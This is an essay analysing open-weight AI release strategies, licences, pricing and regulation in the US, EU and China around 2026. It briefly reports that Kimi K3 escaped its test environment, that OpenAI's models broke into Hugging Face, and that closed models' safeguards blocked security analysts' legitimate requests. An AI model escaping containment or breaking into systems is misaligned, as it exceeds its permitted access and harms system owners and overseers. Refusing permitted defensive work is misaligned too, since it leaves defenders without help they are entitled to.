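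## Release records and licences: why firms and states open or withhold weights

Stored models go out of date, so users who rely on open weights depend on companies that pay to train new models and then give them to competitors.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

By the price-ceiling formula, a developer that keeps its weights private can charge its running cost plus V − v, the value of its model's advantage over the best alternative, if both cost the same to run. Once it publishes the weights, other hosts can sell the same model at close to cost, and most of that margin disappears. If the developer has enough chips to serve N tasks, publishing pays when

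G > N × (V − v)

where G is everything the company gains from the release. The right-hand side is small for a company whose model is no better than what buyers can already get, and for one with too few chips to serve many customers. The formula overstates the loss somewhat, since Moonshot AI and others go on selling access to models they have published.

Part of G can come from complements, products people use together with a model. Nvidia sells more chips when free models lead more people to run AI. Amazon rents out servers and tuned Ergo for its own chips. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees China doing the same on a national scale by giving away weights and selling the technology around them.

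But a cloud business can also be a reason to keep a model closed. Alibaba sold the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the most likely reason is commercial, because Alibaba has the servers to meet demand and wants clients to buy its other services. Then, on 13 August 2026, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first model in its top "Max" class that it had opened, according to *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑* (吕, 2026) in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The complement motive explains Nvidia's releases well, but it doesn't predict what a cloud company will do.

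A free model also wins over programmers, whose tools and fine-tuned versions make it more useful. Days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. OpenAI released gpt-oss six months later, and two days after that it launched the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model. Elon Musk's company xAI has published its older models Grok-1 and Grok-2.5 but keeps Grok 4.6 closed, as 吕 notes. Both companies try to attract developers with models they could no longer sell at much of a premium.

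Companies that have fallen behind have the least to lose by releasing their weights. Robin Li, head of the Chinese search company Baidu, argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead of open ones. But in February 2025, a few weeks after R1's release, Baidu announced that it would open its next Ernie model.

China's chip shortage has a similar effect because it keeps N small. Webster notes that startups with limited access to chips struggle to serve their users while training the next model. Moonshot's halt to new subscriptions after it launched Kimi K3 fits this. Open weights also let Moonshot reach foreign customers who would not send their data to servers in China, since an American host can run the model for them.

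The evidence is weakest for recruiting. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that publishing research and models was more a cultural act than a commercial one, and that it made a company attractive to work for. Webster thinks the attention DeepSeek received showed other startups that openness helps attract talent and investors. But in the summer of 2025, Meta hired leading researchers with pay packages reportedly worth over $100 million, just as it was turning away from open weights. Openness may matter more to companies that cannot pay such sums.

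Most releases serve several of these purposes at once, so it is hard to say which one was decisive. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) gives five explanations for the Chinese releases and warns that several may apply at different levels.

### Meta from Llama to Muse Spark Open

Meta is a useful case because the same chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has chosen both to release and to withhold model weights. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to request a licence. When Meta published Llama 3.1 a year later, Zuckerberg gave two business reasons for openness. Meta did not sell access to its models, so giving them away cost it no revenue. Apple's rules had also limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want to depend on another company's closed platform again.

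Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025. Meta later admitted that it had raised the model's benchmark scores by testing specialised versions that it had not released (Fortune, 2026). In July 2025, Zuckerberg warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. Meta announced a new model in *Introducing Muse Spark* on 8 April 2026 and withheld its weights.

*Life After Llama*, an article in an AI newsletter, reports that Muse Spark led in some health and image tests but fell short in coding and agent work. Meta therefore closed its best model while it was still behind, which doesn't fit a simple rule that followers open their models and leaders close them. Zuckerberg's first reason for openness in 2024 was that Meta had no model sales to lose, but this no longer applied once Meta began selling access with Muse Spark 1.1. Meta charged a fraction of its rivals' prices, and *Meta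 Sparks A Price War*, from the same newsletter, notes that it can subsidise its models with advertising revenue.

Zuckerberg nevertheless announced a return to open weights in his essay of 10 August 2026. Besides making an argument about the balance of power, he asks for policies that would help Meta catch up. He wants the United States to protect distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and to loosen its restrictions on training data. He opposes restricting foreign open models but supports export controls on chips. He also proposes that leading labs give the government unfinished versions of new models, so it can repair critical systems without delaying releases.

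In the essay, Meta promises only to release "some" open models. Zuckerberg writes that the most dangerous scenario is one where labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves, but also that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". A company that believes this has a reason to sell its best model for a couple of months before publishing it. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each model meets them, which also gives Meta a procedure for withholding a model.

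Meta kept its most specific promise, to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026) reported on the day of the essay that Meta would do so "in coming weeks", and the weights came out 66 days later, on 15 October. Meta named the model Muse Spark Open, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it is version 1.2. Meta gave it additional safety training before release. The company's developer site lists Muse Spark 1.3, so the open model is at least one version behind the one Meta sells.

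### What each licence allows

A model's licence sets out what users may do with its weights. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek chose for R1, lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0, the licence for gpt-oss and, according to the host Baseten, for Muse Glimmer, allows the same things and adds a patent licence, which users lose if they sue anyone for patent infringement over the model. Neither MIT nor Apache 2.0 restricts who may host the model or how much money they make from it.

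Chinese developers' newer licences do.

| Model | Who faces an extra condition | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | The same products | Display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 | Hosting companies with over $20 million in yearly revenue | Sign an agreement with Moonshot |
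| Qwen3.8-Max (August 2026, reported plan) | Large commercial users with over $20 million in yearly revenue | Sign an agreement with Alibaba |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hosting companies with over $10 billion in yearly revenue | Pass a security review by Z.AI |

Moonshot AI called K2's licence "modified MIT" but dropped that name for K3 (Willison, 2026). K3's licence still begins with a broad permission to run, alter and sell the model. Its condition on hosts applies to any company that lets customers control the model's inputs, settings or training data, for example through an API. The $20 million threshold counts all revenue of the company and its affiliates, including revenue unrelated to K3. The blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

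The licence bars a large host without an agreement from using K3, or any model derived from it, for "any commercial purpose", not only hosting. Such a host could not, for instance, download K3 and build it into a shopping assistant, even though customers would have no direct access to the model. Any company may still use K3 internally, or through Moonshot or one of its certified hosts. Companies that use K3 through Moonshot or a certified host are also exempt from the duty to display the name, so a company like Cursor could build a product on K3 through a certified host without telling its customers.

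Kimi K3's licence does not ban training competing models on the model's outputs. But the data company Databricks, which offers Kimi models on its platform, forbids its customers to use them or their outputs to build or distil a competing model. People who download the weights from Hugging Face do not need to accept Databricks' terms. American agencies accuse Moonshot, Kimi's developer, of distilling Claude to build a competing model.

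Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3 affects far fewer companies. Its $10 billion threshold covers the largest cloud providers but not specialised hosts such as Fireworks or Together AI. The companies it covers may find it harder to satisfy than Moonshot's. noze's *GLM-5.3* explains that Z.AI decides what the security review examines and how, so a company cannot know in advance how to pass. Z.AI could use the review to prevent misuse or to keep the biggest clouds from selling its model. It released earlier models such as GLM-4.5 under the plain MIT licence.

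Meta released Muse Spark Open under its own licence, with "limited commercial terms" that it says let many developers use the model for free. Third parties can still adapt the model. Unsloth, for example, converted it for ordinary computers and published the result, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, under the same licence. Meta gave its small model a permissive licence and its large one a restrictive licence, as one would expect if companies restrict the models they could otherwise sell.

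*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that licence terms are often hard to enforce, and cites the alleged Chinese military use of Llama. That is true of armies and anonymous users, but a large cloud company is easier to hold to a licence because it advertises the models it hosts and has assets to lose in court.

### How licence fees change the price ceiling

A host that pays the developer a share s of its revenue keeps only 1 − s of each dollar. To cover its running cost c, it has to charge at least c ÷ (1 − s), so the highest price a closed leader can charge rises to

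p ≤ c ÷ (1 − s) + (V − v)

吕 reports that Moonshot's share can reach 30 percent and that Moonshot negotiates each case separately. Alibaba had not settled its share in August. A host that gives up 30 percent must charge 43 percent more than its running cost to break even. In the earlier invented examples, this would raise the ceiling on a closed rival's price from $1 to $1.21 for summarising a contract, and from $205 to about $207 for fixing a difficult software fault. Fees of this size hardly weaken the check on closed rivals' prices, because running costs are small compared with the difference in quality.

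The agreements could matter more if a developer used them to set its hosts' prices. The day after Muse Spark Open came out, five hosts all charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, according to ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026). They might have matched each other's prices or agreed terms with Meta. As with K3, having several hosts did not lower the price at first. Customers can still turn to another developer's open model, so competition between Kimi, GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek limits what any of their developers can demand.

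These licences only slightly weaken the protection that open weights give against an access cutoff for anyone who runs the model privately. A hospital or ministry with its own servers can keep using K3 internally without asking Moonshot. It is less protected if it rents the model from a large cloud provider, because the provider would need Moonshot's agreement and perhaps, in practice, Beijing's tolerance. The licence therefore gives Moonshot back some of the control that a closed developer has over its customers, but only over those who use the model through a large host.

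### China's support for openness and control

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled K3, China's leader, Xi Jinping, urged the audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, 2026). Some commentators concluded that China had committed itself to open weights.

Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thinks that goes too far. Xi presented four views on AI, and the one after openness called for "security and controllability". He ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. A 2023 Chinese regulation on generative AI had already committed the state to equal emphasis on development and security. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, before large language models existed. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*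 adds that Chinese officials use "open source" loosely enough to include chip designs, so Beijing could stop companies from publishing models without abandoning the slogan.

Webster concludes that the government hasn't decided how to balance the two aims. It could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so it evidently found their risks acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change its mind. The best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, their training includes some political restrictions, and anyone using one to reach many people in China would have to go through platforms that check identities. He thinks the government is more likely to change course after cyberattacks on Chinese interests or a demonstration that a model can help make a biological weapon. Even then, officials might require safer training data or stronger refusals instead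 of a ban.

Other observers also think China could withdraw its support for open models. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, judge that the state played a substantial role in the success of Chinese open models but that its help is not guaranteed to continue. Mark Witzke, a researcher whom Shen (2026) interviewed for the South China Morning Post, thinks China may come to consider the strongest models too dangerous to release, especially in open form. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, sees signs that Beijing is moving towards different rules for different tiers of open models.

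Webster also suggests that Beijing can be relaxed because Chinese models trail American ones. Experts in China told him that if AI systems turn out to be dangerous in some unexpected way, the Americans will probably find out first. Chinese officials would then have time to block the next open release. This reason would no longer apply if a Chinese company took the lead.

### American policy and the July 2026 letter

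The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also supported open weights. It argued that open models have strategic value because they could become world standards in business and research, and that America therefore needs leading ones of its own. The plan left the decision to publish to developers, but sought to encourage them by proposing easier access to computing power for startups and academics, and help for small businesses that want to adopt open models. A year later, its main drafter, Dean Ball, who was by then at OpenAI, expressed surprise that Beijing still allowed companies to publish models as strong as K3.

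K3 tested how far American support extended to foreign models. Officials debated restrictions on Chinese models, and the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology without permission. The industry responded in the letter that Microsoft published in late July, asking policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open weights so that the benefits of AI would be shared widely instead of concentrated in a few hands.

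Most of the well-known signatories of the letter profit from cheap models. *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI* (Prior, 2026) lists 25 companies as signatories of the first version. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware, and Microsoft rents out servers. Perplexity and Replit build products on models, so they gain when models get cheaper. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in many such companies. Hugging Face distributes open models, and Mistral makes them. These interests explain why so many companies without a frontier model were ready to sign, but they don't refute the letter.

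According to Prior, OpenAI and Anthropic had both lobbied for tighter restrictions on open-weight releases. Altman wrote on 24 July that he wanted America to win with both open and closed models, and by 26 July OpenAI had signed the letter, which did not oblige it to publish anything. Anthropic did not sign, and neither did Amazon, which has close commercial ties to Anthropic. Yet Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, so whether a company signed is a poor guide to what it will publish.

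Each of the two governments wants the rest of the world to build on its own country's open models. That rivalry supports the counterweight claim for now, because each has a reason not to let the other dominate open releases. Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, published a similar argument in August that restrictions can no longer determine who leads in AI once innovation spreads through open releases and developers everywhere.

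### Whether a follower would keep publishing after taking the lead

OpenAI's early history suggests that a company with the leading model would not publish its weights. OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2 in 2019, but in 2020 it sold GPT-3, then the most capable language model, only through an API. Google, however, published BERT in 2018, when it was the best language model of its kind. Hardly anybody sold access to such models then, so Google gave up little revenue. The potential revenue from keeping a model private predicts both companies' decisions better than their rank does. It also helps explain why Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights while the company was behind its competitors.

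Chinese developers have not yet fully shown whether they would still release weights if they took the lead. Moonshot's K3 displaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a prominent ranking for building web pages within a day of its launch, and Moonshot still published the weights eleven days later. But Moonshot had already promised to do so, and K3 led on only one kind of task. No open-weight developer has held a clear general lead for longer than a few weeks.

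So far, the terms of release have changed. In 2025 Moonshot asked only that large companies credit it, but in 2026, when its models were much closer to the frontier, it wanted a share of hosts' revenue. It now sells access for eleven or twelve days before publishing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI planned to delay GLM-5.3 by about two weeks because of the model's hacking skills. A company that took the lead could lengthen the delay to several months, or publish only its older versions as xAI does, and still call itself open. Either approach would let it keep most of the profit from its lead while preserving its standing with developers.

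Open release is therefore better understood as a strategy that suits a crowded field than as a settled habit. While several developers have models of similar quality, each loses little by publishing its weights, and one that stops can expect users to switch to another's model. The supply of good trailing models is thus fairly secure even if any one company changes its mind. There is much less reason to expect open weights from a developer that pulls far ahead. If that developer were Chinese, Beijing would also lose the chance to see American developers encounter the dangers first.

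## Laws and proposals that could end open release

Governments can restrict open-weight models by regulating the developers that train them, their publication, the hosts, the users, or the chips. Only rules on developers, publication or chips can keep a model from becoming public. Rules on hosts and users apply once copies are circulating, but they can still greatly reduce how many people use a model. Many rules do not yet distinguish open models from closed ones, according to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), so a law written for services like ChatGPT can affect open release by accident.

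In this table, "slowing" open release means models come out later, and "narrowing" it means fewer models come out or fewer people can use them.

| Acts on | Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | EU duties for models with systemic risk | In force, enforceable since August | Slows it, and could end it for very dangerous models |
| Developer | Frontier AI laws in California and New York | California's in force, New York's due in January 2027 | Slows it slightly |
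| Developer | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in the US Congress | Would end it for new American frontier models |
| Publication | Chinese export controls on weights | Under discussion | Could end it for the leading Chinese models |
| Host | US liability for hosting Chinese models | Considered, not adopted | Would narrow it |
| User | Bans on Chinese models in US government systems | Partly in force | Narrows it |
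| User | Disclosure of Chinese models by US companies | Under discussion | Would narrow it slightly |
| Chips | US licences for remote access to chips | In force since November | Slows new Chinese models |

### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act imposes four basic duties on providers of general-purpose models: keeping technical documentation, giving information to companies that build on the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains that open-source models are exempt only from the first two. Foreign providers of open-source models also don't have to appoint a representative in the EU.

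To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer has to publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information, and must not monetise the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The licence also can't forbid commercial use or require a further licence above a certain number of users, according to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* The licences of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss meet these conditions. Llama's fails, and Kimi K3's probably does too because it requires large hosts to sign an agreement. A developer that wants a share of its hosts' revenue therefore probably has to give up the exemption, but this would mean little more than some extra documentation.

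Developers also lose the exemption if their model has systemic risk, the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the additional duties for such models apply to open-source ones. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and a provider can argue that a model above it poses no such risk.

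The threshold is only loosely related to capability. By the 6ND formula, DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token, on about 15 trillion tokens, so it took

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵

operations, well over the threshold. Yet V3, released five months later, beat it on most common tests. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion weights per token and would reach the threshold after about 40 trillion tokens, or sooner if Meta also used a lot of reinforcement learning.

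Companies that fine-tune someone else's model rarely take on these duties. According to CADE, they may count as providers if they use more than a third of the original training compute. Harvey trained Kimi K3 further for about 216,000 chip-hours, or about 8 × 10²³ operations at an assumed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per chip. Even if K3's own training had only just reached the EU threshold, Harvey would have needed more than four times that much compute to exceed a third of it.

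### Duties that a developer cannot meet after release

Under the Act, providers of models with systemic risk have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. An open-weight developer can test the model before release, but afterwards it learns of an incident only if somebody reports it, and it cannot make users install a safer version. Guarding the weights against theft is also pointless when anyone can download them. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant gaps here in the Act and in the code of practice that providers can follow to comply with it.

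The EU AI Act does not forbid publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk, but an open-weight developer has to do nearly all its risk reduction before release. A developer that cannot make the weights safe enough by themselves has to withhold them or keep the model off the European market. Meta's licence for Llama 4 gave no rights to companies based in the EU, but a clause like this doesn't stop anyone from downloading the files.

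The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Providers of models on the market before August 2025, such as R1 and Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

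After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a European Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls a recall the most severe measure in the EU AI Act. OpenAI could comply by switching a model off. Moonshot AI could delete K3 from Hugging Face, but it could not remove copies that others had already downloaded, such as one on a bank's server in Frankfurt.

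The first enforcement cases concern closed developers. Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in mid-October. In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. It is still unclear how the Commission would treat an open-weight developer that had complied before release but could not control its model afterwards.

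### US measures against Chinese models

American policy has alternated between supporting open weights and threatening Chinese ones. In August 2025 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). That summer, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, adds that the department considered putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which American companies cannot export controlled goods without a licence. A proposed executive order would have made companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. None of these measures went ahead, because officials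 who feared they would harm innovation resisted them.

Kimi K3's launch revived the debate in July 2026. By then several of these officials had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Axios. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said it seemed certain that some Chinese companies would be listed.

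Four months later, officials had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The administration seems to have postponed the question of a ban, although Mozilla describes the outcome as a decision against one. The preferred approach, which one of Axios's sources described as "slower and more durable" than a ban, consists of purchasing rules, threats of Entity List designations and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models.

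The threatened Entity List designation would limit what American companies could export to Moonshot, but downloading its weights is not an export. The threatened Treasury sanctions could forbid Americans to do business with Moonshot at all. A large American host could then no longer sign the agreement that K3's licence requires, so it could not legally sell access to the model. Models under the plain MIT licence require no such agreement, so Chinese developers that ask for a share of hosts' revenue have made their models easier for Washington to block.

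According to Sharma, the restrictions Congress has passed apply to government purchases, such as Pentagon systems and federal contracts. In December 2025, the annual defence bill ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. These rules do not apply to private users, but a contractor that wants government work may find it simplest to avoid Chinese models altogether.

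Reuters reported in November 2026 that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a plan to make private companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the plan had much support within the administration. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. It told Reuters that it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through American providers. Reuters had reported in September that a federal website was also using an Alibaba model, to help people search proposed regulations.

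Requiring companies to disclose which models they use would leave every model legal. It would mainly affect companies that prefer not to name their supplier, as Cursor did when it built on Kimi K2.5. Two Republican House committee chairs are already investigating American companies' use of Chinese models and have written to Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker.

### American bills and state laws

In 2024 California nearly enacted a law that would have been much harder on open-weight developers. Senate Bill 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and required developers to be able to shut them down completely. Critics objected that nobody could shut down copies on other people's computers, and legislators limited the duty to copies the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it regulated models by size and cost instead of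 by how risky their use was.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, reported that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. The best open models were much weaker then than in 2026, so the NTIA's conclusion is of little use in judging today's models, but its advice to keep collecting evidence still applies.

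California adopted a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about the models' safety and report serious incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish a safety plan. The law does not exempt open-weight models, but it doesn't require anyone to be able to switch them off. Its threshold is ten times the EU's, so many open models probably fall below it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027.

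The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It had not become law by early December. The bill would end open release at the American frontier by stopping the training of new models, but that would also stop OpenAI and Anthropic from training theirs. If Chinese developers kept training new models, they would catch up with the American frontier within months at current lags. Without an international agreement, the bill might therefore prevent an American monopoly but give China the lead.

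### What export controls can reach after publication

American export law has mostly not restricted published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) notes that the rule exempted models with widely available weights. Just Security attributes the exemption partly to concerns like those that provoked the backlash against SB 1047. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, and the Commerce Department does not currently enforce the control on weights, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

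In June 2026 the department nonetheless treated remote use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as an export. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a provider exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and gets an answer. If the department's interpretation holds and the exemption for published technology remains, a company could escape controls on a model by publishing its weights. The government would probably close this gap for a dangerous model, but it would have to act before the weights were published.

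Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. The strongest are the chips used to train the next model and the large computers used to run the current one. Control over the model files is much weaker because anyone can copy a small model like Muse Glimmer and run it at home, though running Kimi K3 takes a data-centre server.

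*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. A ban would probably combine orders for Hugging Face to delete the files, for American clouds to stop running the model, and for companies to remove it from their products. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that this would work better than critics expect, because American law can reach both the websites that distribute weights and the cloud companies that run them. A ban would drive the model underground, where ordinary companies would not want to use it.

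MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop only legitimate American users, while bad actors abroad would download the model anyway. MacCarthy replies that governments also ban guns and child pornography even though some people disobey. But he concedes that users and companies outside American jurisdiction are a real problem, and proposes cooperating with China to address it.

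MacCarthy and Peng mostly describe different users. A ban would stop law-abiding companies, whose ability to switch to open models holds down prices. It would do little against a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group with its own chips. A ban would also be easiest to enforce on the largest models, because few people can run them without a hosting provider. Those models also matter most for keeping up with the frontier. A ban could therefore weaken open models as an economic check well before it removed the security risk.

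### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that limit speech, especially those that require permission to publish. Courts had to apply it to software in the 1990s, when the government required licences to post encryption code online. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That argument is weaker for weights, since nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code. But researchers study weights to learn how models work, which they can do only if someone shares them.

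In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) acknowledges that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to justify a ban, could delay a film only briefly and had to allow a prompt court decision. Similar rules for weights would make it harder for an official to block a competitor to the leading labs by ignoring its license application.

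Even if weights are speech, a court could uphold a ban on publishing them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. The same reasoning could support a rule against publishing weights that give real help with biological weapons. A ban on every Chinese model would be harder to defend this way, because it would cover harmless models too.

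Sharma thinks a ban on downloads might be unlawful. One obstacle is a federal statute that prevents the president from using emergency economic powers to block trade in "informational materials". Courts relied on it in 2020 to stop restrictions on the Chinese video app TikTok. Courts have not settled whether model weights would qualify as informational materials, and Congress could change the statute.

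### China's planned legislation

Since Chinese companies make the best open models, Beijing could do more to end open release near the frontier than Washington or Brussels. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that China's Ministry of Commerce was discussing tighter export controls with large technology companies. According to the Trivium China Podcast, the talks covered the transfer of training data and model weights abroad. If exporting weights required a licence, developers would need one to release a model openly, because posting the weights for anyone to download also exports them.

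The Wire China noted that in his July speech Xi Jinping called for laws, technological monitoring, early-warning systems and emergency response as well as open source. On 3 November, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported, China's planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If officials adopted the tiered approach that the Jamestown Foundation expects, small models could stay open while the strongest ones needed approval. Most users would notice little at first, but the best available open models would then be American, and these lag the frontier by about twice as much as Chinese ones.

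China would also lose an advantage if it ended open release. When developers publish weights, Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to popular models, which the Jamestown Foundation says helps offset American chip controls. Uren still suspects that frequent, highly capable open releases are coming to an end, because he doubts the Chinese government will stay comfortable with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

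### Whether restrictions protect incumbents

David Sacks, a White House adviser and longtime advocate of open-source AI, accuses the leading closed labs of asking the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Economists call it regulatory capture when companies get a regulator to serve their interests instead of the public's. An anonymous source told Axios that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

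Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied supporting a ban on open-weight models. According to *Responsibility follows control*, he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good and backed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such tests could still favour Anthropic. If an open-weight developer and a closed one had identical models that could help build a weapon, only the closed developer could pass by adding filters on its servers.

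That result alone isn't evidence of capture, because the open model would be more dangerous. A rule that burdened open models regardless of danger would be stronger evidence, for example one requiring every developer to be able to switch off every copy of its model. The lobbying reports are evidence about companies' motives, and the price data show that companies have something to gain, but neither is enough to determine whether a particular rule is justified. For that, regulators need to know what the model can do and how much harm its closed equivalent could cause with its filters on.

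MacCarthy complains of the opposite problem, that the administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open-weight models, partly because Nvidia and the Little Tech Association led a successful campaign. Lobbying can therefore also protect companies that profit from open models. MacCarthy opposes banning open models as such, but argues that they need the same reviews as closed ones because both can misbehave. Kimi K3, for example, got out of its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's system. A mistaken approval would also be harder to undo for an open model.

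Restrictions can also leave defenders worse off. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack code. According to Uren, it instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. This is good evidence that capable open models help defenders, but closed providers could meet much of the same need by loosening restrictions for verified security teams. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that Washington's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 helped Chinese open-weight developers, so restrictions on American models may not keep American companies ahead.

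Some proposals try to avoid both complaints by basing the rules on each model's risk. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness based on risk assessments, and an article in Just Security likewise recommends deciding how to release each model according to its risks. This could allow the open release of most models while withholding a few, but the effect would depend on who set the thresholds. Regulators could get biased advice if they relied only on closed developers, which have the most to gain from a low threshold, or only on Nvidia and the hosts, which would gain from a high one.

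## Safety tests and release rules at dangerous capability levels

Even if open release stays legal everywhere, developers may stop publishing their best weights because the models have become too dangerous. The argument that this would bring back monopoly has five steps:

1. Some capabilities, such as expert hacking or help with biological weapons, could let a small group cause mass harm.
2. Nobody can recall published weights, and provider-side safeguards (the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers) don't come with them.
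3. Responsible developers and governments will therefore withhold the weights of models that have these capabilities.
4. Closed developers will keep using such models themselves and selling access to customers they trust.
5. A few companies will then have exclusive control of the capabilities that are most dangerous for a few companies to control.

Open weights would still hold down the price of ordinary work but would no longer limit anyone's power where it matters most. Developers have not yet behaved as the argument predicts. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 knowing the model was unusually good at hacking. A policy DeepSeek published in December is the clearest sign that this may change.

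### Evidence of danger from hacking

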